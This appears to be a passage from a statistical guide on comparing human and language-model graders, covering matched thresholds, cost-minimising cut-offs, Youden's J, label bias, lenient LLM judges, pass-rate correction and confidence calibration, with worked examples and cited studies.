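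A latent-variable model can estimate how much evidence each rating provides. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe a Bayesian version in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which they adapted from earlier work on people and image classifiers. In this model, the person and the machine each have an underlying score for every possible answer, with a higher mean for the correct one. Only the machine's scores are observed. The person tends to choose the answer with the highest hidden score, and reports low, medium or high confidence depending on where that score falls between cut-points, which work like the thresholds in signal detection theory. The model estimates the means, the cut-points and the correlation between the two sets of scores from items with known answers. It then uses the person's choice and confidence rating, together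 with the machine's scores, to calculate the probability of each answer to a new item. Estimating the correlation prevents the model from counting agreement as two independent pieces of evidence when the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes.

Yáñez and colleagues also propose a much simpler method based on logistic regression. For a choice between two answers, the log odds of the first are

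β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

where x_H is the person's confidence, with a plus sign if they chose the first answer and a minus sign if they chose the second, and x_M is the same for the machine. The fitted weights reflect how accurate each grader is and how informative its confidence is. More graders simply add more terms.

They tested both methods on a task where 171 neuroscience experts and three Llama 2 language models had to say which of two versions of a research abstract reported the real results. The experts made 503 judgments on 100 pairs and were right about 70% of the time, less often than the models. Even so, adding a human to a team of one, two or three models always improved the team's accuracy. When the researchers used only the choices and not the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably improved accuracy. On a second task, naming objects in distorted photographs, teams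 with a human did as well without the confidence ratings as with them.

The regression was also more accurate than the Bayesian model on the abstracts, and it took seconds, while the Bayesian model would have taken 12 or 13 days. The regression may have been more accurate partly because the Bayesian model required the experts' slider ratings of confidence to be reduced to three levels. The experts were right 63% of the time at the lowest level, 67% at the middle one and 82% at the highest, so most of the useful information was in the difference between the middle and highest levels.

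The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears, because the tests treated the teams as independent even though they shared members and judged the same items. Yáñez and colleagues also chose language models that were not too far ahead of the experts, because a person can add little to a model that is nearly always right. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and much stronger models would leave less room for improvement on this task.

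In the study, both methods also used the same parameters for every expert, so one person's "high confidence" counted as much as another's, even if the second person used the phrase far more freely. Fitting separate cut-points for each expert would solve this, but it requires many judgments from each person, and these experts had judged only three pairs each.

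## Comparing graders at matched thresholds

Model B judges the same items as H and A. It has a d′ of 2.0 and a threshold of 2.0, so it flags 50.0% of flawed items and 2.3% of sound ones. Its AUC is .921, compared with .856 for H. But on a set where half the items are flawed, B judges 73.9% of all items correctly, compared with 77.3% for H, because B's threshold is too high for that set. With a threshold of 0.75, B would wrongly flag 22.7% of sound items, the same as H, but would catch 89.4% of flawed items, compared with 77.3% for H.

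### What to hold equal

A person's threshold is hard to move, so a team usually keeps the person's flags and moves the cut-off on the model's scores until the two match on some quantity. The table shows B's rates on the half-flawed set when it is matched to H in three ways. H has a TPR of .773 and an FPR of .227.

| Held equal to H | B's threshold | B's TPR | B's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | .500 | .023 |
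| False-positive rate | 0.75 | .894 | .227 |
| True-positive rate | 1.25 | .773 | .106 |
| Share of items flagged | 1.00 | .841 | .159 |

Matching on the false-positive rate suits a team that can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms, for instance because each one keeps a good answer from a user. Matching on the true-positive rate suits a team that has to catch a certain share of flaws and wants as few false alarms as possible.

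Matching on the share flagged makes sense when people have to follow up every flag and can only handle a fixed number. The team can also set the threshold without reference labels, by counting flags. And if two graders flag equally many items in the same set, the one that catches more flawed items must also flag fewer sound ones, so it is better on both counts. However, the threshold depends on how common flaws are. On a set where a tenth of items are flawed, B would need a threshold of about 0.79, not 1.00, to flag as many items as H.

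B wins all these comparisons because its ROC curve lies above H's everywhere. If the curves crossed, the winner could depend on which quantity the team held equal, so the team should choose that quantity in advance.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

If a team can say how bad each kind of error is, it can give each grader its own best threshold and compare the costs that remain. Let C_M be the cost of missing a flawed item and C_F the cost of flagging a sound one, each measured relative to the right decision on that item. With a share π of items flawed, the expected cost per item is

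π × C_M × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × C_F × FPR

Raising the threshold k slightly loses some flawed items that sit exactly at k and spares some sound ones. Their densities at k are φ(k − d′) and φ(k), where φ is the standard normal density. The cost is lowest where the loss and the saving balance:

π × C_M × φ(k − d′) = (1 − π) × C_F × φ(k)

The ratio φ(k − d′)/φ(k) equals exp(d′k − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

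k* = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − π)C_F / (π C_M)]

The same ratio of densities is the slope of the ROC curve, so the best operating point is where the slope equals (1 − π)C_F/(π C_M). *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) gives the condition in this form, which doesn't require normal distributions.

Suppose a tenth of the items are flawed and missing a flaw is five times as costly as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as 1, the costs per 1,000 items are:

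| Grader | Own threshold | Cost | Best threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.75 | 317 | 1.14 | 294 |
| A | 1.75 | 335 | 1.14 | 294 |
| B | 2.00 | 270 | 1.29 | 208 |

H and A have the same cost at their best thresholds, as they should with equal discrimination. B has the lowest cost both before and after thresholds are adjusted, but more than half of its eventual lead over H comes from moving its own threshold. If nobody can move H's threshold in practice, the relevant costs are 317 for H and 208 for B.

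Few teams know precisely how much worse one type of error is than the other. Smits points out that they don't need the exact ratio, only a judgment about which error is more important to avoid. A team can also weight the errors by several ratios, say 2, 5 and 10, and check whether the same grader does best each time.

### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Youden's J (TPR − FPR) measures how far an operating point lies above the ROC diagonal, which represents guessing. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Many researchers choose the threshold that maximises J because this seems to require no information about prevalence or how serious each kind of error is. J is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, which in the equal-variance model is at k = d′/2. H's threshold of 0.75 already maximises its J, at .55. Moving B's threshold to 1.0 raises its J from .48 to .68.

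Smits shows that this choice does assume a cost ratio. The best slope is 1 only if

C_M / C_F = (1 − π) / π

When half the items are flawed, J therefore weights a missed flaw and a false alarm equally. When a tenth are flawed, it weights a missed flaw nine times as heavily as a false alarm, and when three quarters are flawed, it weights a false alarm three times as heavily as a missed flaw. Hardly anyone changes how they weigh the two errors in this way from one set of items to the next.

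The harm from maximising J depends on how far the team's real weighting of the two errors is from the one J implies. Suppose a tenth of items are flawed and each false alarm counts as a loss of 1. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, B's J-maximising threshold gives a loss of 222 per 1,000 items, not far above the minimum of 208. If the two errors are equally bad, the same threshold gives a loss of 159, while the best threshold, 2.10, gives 70. Smits accepts that J can suit a health system that screens for a rare disease, where a false alarm only sends someone to a doctor, but objects to it as a default.

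Using J to choose between graders causes a similar problem. In one example that Collot and colleagues use to recommend balanced accuracy, two judges looked at 1,000 responses, of which 200 broke a rule. The first judge caught 50 violations with 20 false alarms, and the second caught 40 with none. Balanced accuracy is higher for the first judge, .61 to .60. That judge finds ten more violations but raises 20 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for filtering responses only if a missed violation is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm.

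Collot and colleagues want to measure differences between AI systems, not to filter responses, and a higher J does preserve more of a true difference. But it doesn't take account of random noise in the measured rates. If a judge flags a share q of responses, its power to detect a small difference depends on

(TPR − FPR) / √[q(1 − q)]

The judge with no false alarms scores 1.02 on this measure. The other judge, which has the higher balanced accuracy, scores .88 and would need about a third more responses to detect the same small difference. The same reversal occurs with H and A when about a tenth of items are flawed. H preserves more of a true difference, but A needs a fifth fewer items to detect it. The simulation that favoured balanced accuracy drew each judge's two rates at random between 0 and 1, so half the candidates were worse than guessing. Such judges are easy to identify with J,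 but J is less reliable for choosing between two reasonably good ones.

### Setting the threshold on some items and testing it on others

A matched comparison needs two sets of labelled items, and Collot and colleagues give the same advice for any threshold that a team tunes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the quantity to be matched, such as H's false-positive rate, on the first set.
2. Find the cut-off that gives the model the same value on that set.
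3. Fix the cut-off and calculate both graders' rates on the second set.
4. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap that redraws the items in both sets and repeats the first three steps each time.

If the team uses the same set to choose B's cut-off and to compare the graders, the match looks perfect because the cut-off is also fitted to chance variation in that set. Suppose the first set has 100 sound items, and the team sets B's cut-off to flag 22.7% of them. On new items, B's underlying false-positive rate would typically be between about .15 and .31, and its true-positive rate between about .83 and .93. B's true-positive rate is above H's .773 throughout that range, but a grader with a smaller lead might fall below it. H's false-positive rate is also an estimate, which adds to the uncertainty. The report should therefore give both rates for both graders on the second set, where the match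 will only be approximate.

Some models use so few different scores that no cut-off gives the target false-positive rate. For example, flagging every score of 80 or more might give a rate of .15, and also flagging scores of 70 might raise it to .30. If the team flags every item that scores 80 or more and a random half of those that score 70, the rate will be about .225.

### A matched comparison in breast screening

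In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system on 257,671 mammograms from women screened in the Region of Southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. Two radiologists had read each mammogram at the time, and the researchers compared the AI with the first reader. The system had no built-in threshold for recalling a woman, so they tried two. One matched the first reader's sensitivity (the true-positive rate) and the other matched the first reader's specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

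| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 63.7% | 97.8% | 2.7% |
| AI, matched on sensitivity | 63.7% | 96.5% | 4.0% |
| AI, matched on specificity | 58.6% | 97.8% | 2.7% |

The AI did worse at both thresholds. A loss of 1.3 points of specificity led to 3,369 more recalls, an increase of 48%, because nearly all the women were healthy. With specificity matched, the AI caught 104 fewer of the 2,041 cancers.

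Elhakim and colleagues set the thresholds on the same mammograms that they used for the test, but the sample was so large that overfitting would have made little difference. A bigger concern is that the thresholds may not work elsewhere. They were 9.57 and 9.71 on the AI's scale from 0 to 10, so a small shift in scores would change the recall rate considerably, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines.

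The labels are a more serious problem. A cancer counted if doctors diagnosed it after a recall or if it came to light within about two years, before the next screening. The radiologists decided whom to recall, so if the AI flagged a woman they did not recall, nobody checked whether she had cancer. If her cancer then took longer than about two years to appear, the AI's flag counted as a false alarm. At matched sensitivity, the first reader and the AI each caught 1,301 cancers, but the first reader caught more of those found at screening (85% against 79%) and the AI caught more of those that came to light later (25% against 7%). When the researchers included cancers found at the next screening or later, the AI's sensitivity was higher than the first reader's at both thresholds.

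That result may overstate the AI's accuracy, because the study didn't check whether the AI had marked the right place. Elhakim and colleagues cite earlier work on an older version of the system, in which only 58% of its marks on one group of later-appearing cancers were in the correct location. The study therefore doesn't show which of the two reads mammograms better.

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, set the threshold by the share of examinations flagged. They used a different AI system, which flagged the highest-scoring 3% of about a million Norwegian examinations, close to the 3.2% of women whom the radiologists had recalled. The flagged examinations included 67% of all cancers, while two radiologists and a consensus meeting had found 77%. The labels mattered here too, as the AI's AUC was .974 when the researchers counted only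 cancers found at screening and .921 when they added those that appeared between screenings.

Later evidence comes from screening programmes in which AI worked alongside radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for those working without it, at the same false-positive rate of 1.5%. The trial doesn't show how the AI would perform alone, but doctors followed up the women recalled in both groups, so the labels didn't depend on the decisions of one group's readers.

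### Labels that exist only for items a person let through

In other settings, a person's decision determines whether a label exists. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* mentions lending and pretrial release as decisions that risk scores guide. A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases that person. Similarly, a team that blocks suspicious AI answers can't learn from users' complaints whether those answers were flawed.

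Suppose H reviews 1,000 answers, half of them flawed, and releases those it doesn't flag. Users will eventually report on about 387 sound answers and 113 flawed ones. Nobody learns which of the 500 answers H held back were flawed, so H's true-positive and false-positive rates are both unknown.

Scoring a model only on the released answers can also be unfair. A model that receives the same evidence as H has an AUC of .856 on all the answers but only .734 on the released ones, because H has already removed the flawed answers that were easiest for both to detect. A model with the same discrimination but independent errors would keep its AUC of .856, so the comparison penalises a model for resembling H. Counting every answer H blocked as flawed is worse, because H's false-positive rate is then zero by definition and a model loses credit whenever it correctly passes an answer that H wrongly blocked.

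The team can fix this by having experts label a random sample of the answers H blocked. If they examine 100 of the 500 blocked answers, each one counts five times. They should find about 77 flawed and 23 sound, which gives an estimate of 113 + 5 × 77 = 498 flawed answers in all, close to the true 500. This is easier for AI answers than for loans, because an expert can inspect a blocked answer without releasing it. If the team can't get such a sample, it can at least calculate the results twice, counting all the unlabeled answers first as flawed and then as sound, and check whether the same grader does better both times.

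### Lenient model judges

Language models often have a high threshold for flagging flaws in other models' work. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. People had labelled the feedback from six of the feedback-writing models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, which Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. They count accepting a valid comment as a true positive. If rejecting an invalid comment is counted as the true positive instead, most judges had a true-positive rate below .25 and a false-positive rate below .04. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge could miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

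The rates suggest weak discrimination as well as a wrong threshold, though the name refers only to the threshold. Under the equal-variance model, a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones has a c of 1.2, meaning it is very reluctant to reject, and a d′ of only 1.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, so its d′ was also about 1.1. It appears to have had a lower threshold for rejecting comments than the others, but no better ability to tell valid comments from invalid ones.

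One remedy in the study lowers the panel's threshold for rejecting a comment. Under a majority vote, the panel rejected 19% of invalid comments. When any four of the 14 judges could veto a comment, it rejected 31% and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. The veto also reduced the largest error in estimating a writer's share of valid comments from 4.8 percentage points to 2.8. However, it couldn't catch the more than a quarter of invalid comments that all 14 judges missed.

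The other remedy estimates each judge's two error rates from the human labels and corrects for them. With labels for five writers, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. Jain and colleagues present this as twice as good as the veto, but the comparison is uneven because the 1.2 is an average over six tests with one writer each, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst result among six writers.

A model's leniency can vary, and the restaurant graders described earlier had the opposite tendency. In *Represented but misread* (2026), reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' c by .78 on average, and adding a sentence about how common the positive answer was changed it by .42. The changes in d′ were much smaller, .16 and .13. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models refusing unsafe requests.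 A threshold therefore applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and a team that edits the prompt has to match thresholds again.

Prompts can shift graders' thresholds substantially. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), switching four safety judges from a strict rubric to a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models decide whether answers to difficult questions matched the verified ones. Average accuracy was 96.5%. Accepted wrong answers made up 81% of the judges' errors with the most basic prompt and 52% with detailed prompts. Because this measures leniency as a share of errors, a judge that errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers will seem lenient if most of the answers are wrong.

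It can be hard to tell what a prompt has changed. For example, in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether suggestions for improving a website were useful. It approved 43% of the suggestions that human experts had rejected. After the researchers told it to be "VERY HARSH" and to reject a suggestion unless three human annotators would all approve it, its Cohen's kappa with the experts' majority vote rose from .40 to .48.

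The experts had judged only 43 suggestions, so the gain amounts to roughly two more agreements, which could easily be chance. We also can't tell from kappa whether the instruction moved the model's threshold or improved its discrimination. The instruction asked for unanimous approval, while the reference label was a majority vote, so it was a crude way to make the model stricter rather than a better description of the task. Replacing the judge with GPT-5.5 raised kappa to .59, a larger gain than the instruction produced.

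If a model gives scores, moving the cut-off matches thresholds more precisely than rewriting the prompt, because it leaves the ranking of items unchanged.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

A team may only want to know what share of an AI system's answers are correct. In that case, it can leave the judge's threshold alone and correct the total. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a share θ of the answers are correct, the judge's pass rate is

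p = .9θ + .3(1 − θ)

When half the answers are correct, the judge's reported rate is .45 + .15 = .60. When 90% are correct, it is .81 + .03 = .84. The judge therefore overrates the weaker system, underrates the stronger one, and shrinks a real gap of 40 points to 24. The reported rate is right only when θ is .75.

Write a for the share of correct answers that the judge passes and b for the share of incorrect ones. Solving for θ gives

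θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

so .60 becomes .30/.60 = .50 and .84 becomes .54/.60 = .90. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. It divides by a − b, which is the judge's J, so a judge that barely discriminates gives very unstable results.

The judge's rates come from answers that people have also labelled, and the error in those rates carries over to the result. With n answers judged, and m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the human-labelled set, the squared standard error of θ is approximately

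[p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b)²

With 1,000 judged answers, plus 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers labelled by humans, correcting for the judge's errors lowers a measured pass rate of .60 to .50, give or take .10. When most answers are correct, how often the judge passes correct answers matters most, so most of the human-labelled answers should be correct ones.

The judge may not be worth using. If the team ignored it and had people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the system, the margin would be .07. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels used directly, assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge. If half the answers are correct and the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, it must be right more than 85% of the time. At its best threshold, B is right 84% of the time,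 which would fall just short. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The team doesn't have to choose between the two, because human labels on a random sample of the system's answers provide information about both θ and the judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate θ, a and b together by finding the values that make all the human and judge labels most likely. They also restrict the judge's rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels, which prevents extreme estimates when labels are few. This introduces a small bias but reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Letting the judge's rates vary with its confidence reduced the error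 by up to about 30%.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays accurate when the share of correct answers changes, which some popular alternatives do not. But it is accurate only if the judge's two rates stay the same, and a new AI system may well change them by making subtler mistakes. Suppose H's d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.0 on a new system's answers, while its threshold stays at 0.75. H would now catch 60% of flawed answers instead of 77%. If half the answers were flawed, H would flag 41% of all answers, and a correction based on the old rates would put the share of flawed answers at 34%. A team should therefore have people label some of a new system's answers before relying on the correction for that system.

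## Checking and correcting stated confidence

Correcting a pass rate fixes the total but not the probabilities a grader gives individual answers. A team that acts on individual answers, for example by sending every answer with a stated flaw probability of about .30 to a second reviewer, needs those probabilities to be accurate, so roughly 30% of those answers should be flawed. The team can check this by counting the flawed answers, and it can often correct the probabilities if they are wrong.

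### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Suppose A states the probability of a flaw for each of 200 items, half of them flawed, and uses only four values.

| Stated probability | Items | Flawed items | Observed share flawed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .02 | 60 | 6 | .10 | .08 |
| .20 | 40 | 14 | .35 | .15 |
| .80 | 40 | 26 | .65 | .15 |
| .98 | 60 | 54 | .90 | .08 |

A reliability diagram plots how often an outcome occurred against the probability the grader stated for it. A calibrated grader's points lie on the diagonal. Grader A's points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, so its probabilities are too extreme in both directions. For confidence in a verdict, the vertical axis shows the share of verdicts that were right.

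Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |observed share in bin m − average stated probability in bin m|

For A, this is (60 × .08 + 40 × .15 + 40 × .15 + 60 × .08)/200 = .108.

The choice of bins affects the ECE. If all 200 items go into one bin, the average stated probability and the observed share are both .50, and the ECE is zero because the gaps cancel. Narrow bins raise the ECE because chance deviations count as miscalibration. With ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated grader with H's discrimination would have an ECE of about .07 on 200 items and about .02 on 2,000. Two graders' ECEs are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of items and the same binning rule.

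ECE doesn't show whether a grader is overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence minus accuracy. If we treat every probability above .5 as a verdict of "flawed", A's average confidence in its verdicts is 90.8% and its accuracy is 80%, so it is overconfident by 10.8 points.

### The Brier score and its three parts

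The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a flawed item and 0 for a sound one. Lower is better. When every item in a bin has the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated and observed shares, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's observed share and the overall share of flawed items, π. It is high when the grader sorts items into groups with very different flaw rates. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is also the score of a grader that states π for every item. A's score is .013 − .105 + .250 = .158.

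The table compares A with two extreme graders on the same half-flawed set. The last row shows A with the observed shares in place of its four stated probabilities.

| Grader | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States .50 for every item | 0 | 0 | 0 | .250 | .500 |
| States .51 for flawed items, .49 for sound ones | .490 | .240 | .250 | .240 | 1 |
| A, as stated | .108 | .013 | .105 | .158 | .860 |
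| A, corrected | 0 | 0 | .105 | .145 | .860 |

The grader that gives .51 or .49 has terrible calibration but perfect discrimination, the reverse of the one that always gives .50. Anyone who noticed the pattern could turn it into a flawless grader. The two graders have nearly the same Brier score, so that score alone doesn't show whether a grader needs correcting or replacing.

Comparisons of confidence in verdicts have a further complication. The outcome is now whether the grader was right, so uncertainty depends on each grader's own accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another that reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong, with an accuracy of 80%. The constant model has an ECE of zero, and the other has an ECE of .16. Their Brier scores are .090 and .074, but the constant model's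 score is exactly what its accuracy guarantees, while the varying model's accuracy alone would give .160. A skill score makes this adjustment:

skill = 1 − Brier score/uncertainty

It is zero for the constant model and 54% for the other, whose confidence tells a user which answers to check.

### Recalibrating people and models

Recalibration fits a mapping from scores to probabilities. As with matched thresholds, the team needs one set of labelled items for fitting and another for testing. All judgments of an item should go in the same set. Otherwise, the test will include items that helped to fit the mapping.

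Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters to a grader's score s:

P(flawed) = 1/(1 + exp[−(a + bs)])

In the equal-variance model, this shape is exact if s is the grader's evidence, because the log odds of a flaw are linear in the evidence. The slope b is then d′. For A, on a set where half the items are flawed, a is −1.125 and b is 1.5. If b is positive, the mapping preserves the order of the items, so it creates no ties and leaves the AUC unchanged.

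Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of a flaw never falls as the score rises. Suppose five items with scores of .2, .4, .5, .7 and .9 are sound, flawed, sound, flawed and flawed, respectively. With sound coded as 0 and flawed as 1, the procedure starts with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, which breaks the rule, so the procedure replaces both with their average, and the fitted probabilities are 0, .5, .5, 1, 1. With more data, it keeps merging neighbouring groups until no value is higher than the next.

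This creates ties, which can change the AUC. In the example, the AUC rises from .833 to .917 because the one wrongly ordered pair is now tied and counts as half. Isotonic regression never lowers the AUC on the items used to fit it, but it may on new items. It also overfits small samples, and the five items in the example are too few to justify probabilities of 0 and 1. Platt scaling is safer when there are few labels, and isotonic regression is better when there are hundreds of labels and the true curve has an unusual shape.

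Both methods also work for people. If H uses six verbal categories, the team can give each category a number and fit the mapping the same way. Ideally, each reviewer has a separate mapping, but if each has judged only a few dozen items, a single mapping for the panel is more stable.

### When the share of flawed items changes

Because calibration depends on how common flaws are, a mapping fitted on one set of items can make probabilities worse on another. The corrected version of A is perfectly calibrated when half the items are flawed. If only a tenth are flawed, and A scores flawed and sound items as before, just half of the items it marks .90 will be flawed. Its ECE will be .23, compared with .19 for A's uncorrected probabilities, so the old mapping would be worse than none.

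If only the prevalence has changed, from π to π′, the fix is to adjust the log odds:

new log odds = old log odds + ln[π′/(1 − π′)] − ln[π/(1 − π)]

If the share of flawed items falls from a half to a tenth, each item's odds of being flawed are divided by nine, so a probability of .90 becomes .50 and .65 becomes .17. The team needs an estimate of the new share, which it can get from a small random sample of labelled items. As with correcting a pass rate, the adjustment fails if the flaws have also become subtler, and the team then has to fit a new mapping.

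When confidence is about whether a verdict is correct, the relevant base rate is the grader's accuracy rather than prevalence. A mapping fitted on easy items, where a grader is usually right, will therefore tend to leave the grader overconfident on hard ones.

### Confidence as delivered and after equal recalibration

Someone who will read a grader's probabilities directly, such as an editor looking at a model's confidence on a screen, should evaluate them as given. So should a team with no labelled items. A team that builds a grading pipeline and has labels should evaluate the probabilities after recalibration, using the same fitting items and the same type of mapping for people and models. Comparing a recalibrated model with uncorrected people would credit the model for the team's recalibration.

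The answers can differ considerably, as data from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) show. The researchers gave 1,586 questions on knowledge, reading, reasoning and deception to non-experts recruited online and to the language model GPT-5-mini. The people's verdict was the majority of up to three answers, and the model's was the most common of 20. The researchers fitted the mappings on 40% of the items and tested them on the remaining 952. The last three rows below are calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

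| | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| ECE, raw | .158 | .182 |
| Brier score, raw | .253 | .211 |
| ECE after isotonic regression | .038 | .077 |
| Brier score after isotonic regression | .222 | .174 |
| Brier score from stating own accuracy every time | .250 | .214 |
| Skill, raw | −1% | 2% |
| Skill after isotonic regression | 11% | 19% |

Before recalibration, neither set of confidence figures was very useful. People would have scored slightly better by saying 50% every time, and the model would have scored almost as well by always saying 69%. The model's raw Brier score is much better than the people's, but nearly all of the difference comes from its higher accuracy. After recalibration, both sets of figures are useful, and the model's skill is higher than the people's.

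The raw comparison is also a little unfair to people, because the labels on their slider ("completely unsure" at 0, "somewhat confident" at 50 and "completely certain" at 100) don't define probabilities. Recalibration removes this problem, since it uses the ratings only as scores.

The model's lead of 19% to 11% also needs careful interpretation, because the questions came from eight sources of very different difficulty. The model was right on 87% of the search questions and 19% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Either grader would have reached a skill of about 17% by stating its average accuracy on each source as its confidence for every question from that source. Recalibrated human confidence did worse than this, and the model's did only slightly better. The figures therefore don't establish that GPT-5-mini is better than humans at telling which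 of its answers to similar questions are wrong.

On the three deception tasks, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of estimating or correcting the model's confidence, and none separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance (the AUC was always about .50). One estimate was the share of the model's 20 answers that agreed with the majority. Platt scaling cut this estimate's calibration error (ECE) from .255 to .052, but its AUC stayed at .514. The correction would look like a success if judged by calibration error alone, but the corrected figures could not help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

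Using recalibrated confidence to choose between the human and model answers raised accuracy across all tasks from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

### Overconfidence in people and models

Psychologists have long found that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found the same "hard-easy effect" in 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where average accuracy was 59%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

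Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one in which only difficulty varied. Each model guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. For the 1-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Between those two margins, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

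The five models marketed as reasoning models did far better on this test than the six chat models. Their confidence averaged 53.5% against a true figure of 54.2%, while the chat models' confidence averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. Overconfidence therefore varies too much between models to be a fixed difference between people and AI.

The hard-easy effect also complicates comparisons on shared items. If people are right half the time and a model is right 69% of the time, the items are harder for the people. The people would then look more overconfident even if both adjusted their confidence to difficulty equally poorly. Plotting each grader's confidence against its own accuracy at several levels of difficulty is fairer than comparing two averages.

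Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested the accuracy of models' confidence judgments. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, cite work by Cash and colleagues to conclude that people and models tend to be overconfident on the same tasks, and that their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones similarly well. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, report that some commercial models separated them better than people did on particular tasks, such as predicting American football games. But these experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. With 50 predictions, half of them right, an AUC of .70 has a standard error of about .07, so only a large difference would be detectable.

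The survey also reports that models had trouble adjusting their confidence after the fact to reflect how they had performed, a limitation the researchers did not see in people. A team that recalibrates both graders by fitting a mapping would hide this difference, because the mapping makes the adjustment for them.

### Meta-d′ and how much evidence reaches the confidence rating

The AUC for separating a grader's right verdicts from its wrong ones is called the type 2 AUC, to distinguish it from the AUC for separating flawed items from sound ones. According to *The future of metacognition research*, a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings doesn't affect the type 2 AUC, but the grader's skill at the task does.

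Suppose H and B each have a threshold midway between the average evidence for sound items and for flawed ones, and base their confidence on how far an item's evidence is from that threshold. Both then use all the evidence they have. H's type 2 AUC would be .73 and B's .80, because B has better evidence, with a d′ of 2.0 against H's 1.5. The gap would not show that B is better at judging its own verdicts.

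Psychologists developed meta-d′ to allow for this. It is the d′ that an observer whose confidence used all the available evidence would need to produce the grader's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the grader's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. In the example, H and B both have an M-ratio of 1. If B's type 2 AUC were only .73, its meta-d′ would be about 1.5 and its M-ratio .75. This would mean that B's confidence ratings did not reflect some of the evidence behind its verdicts.

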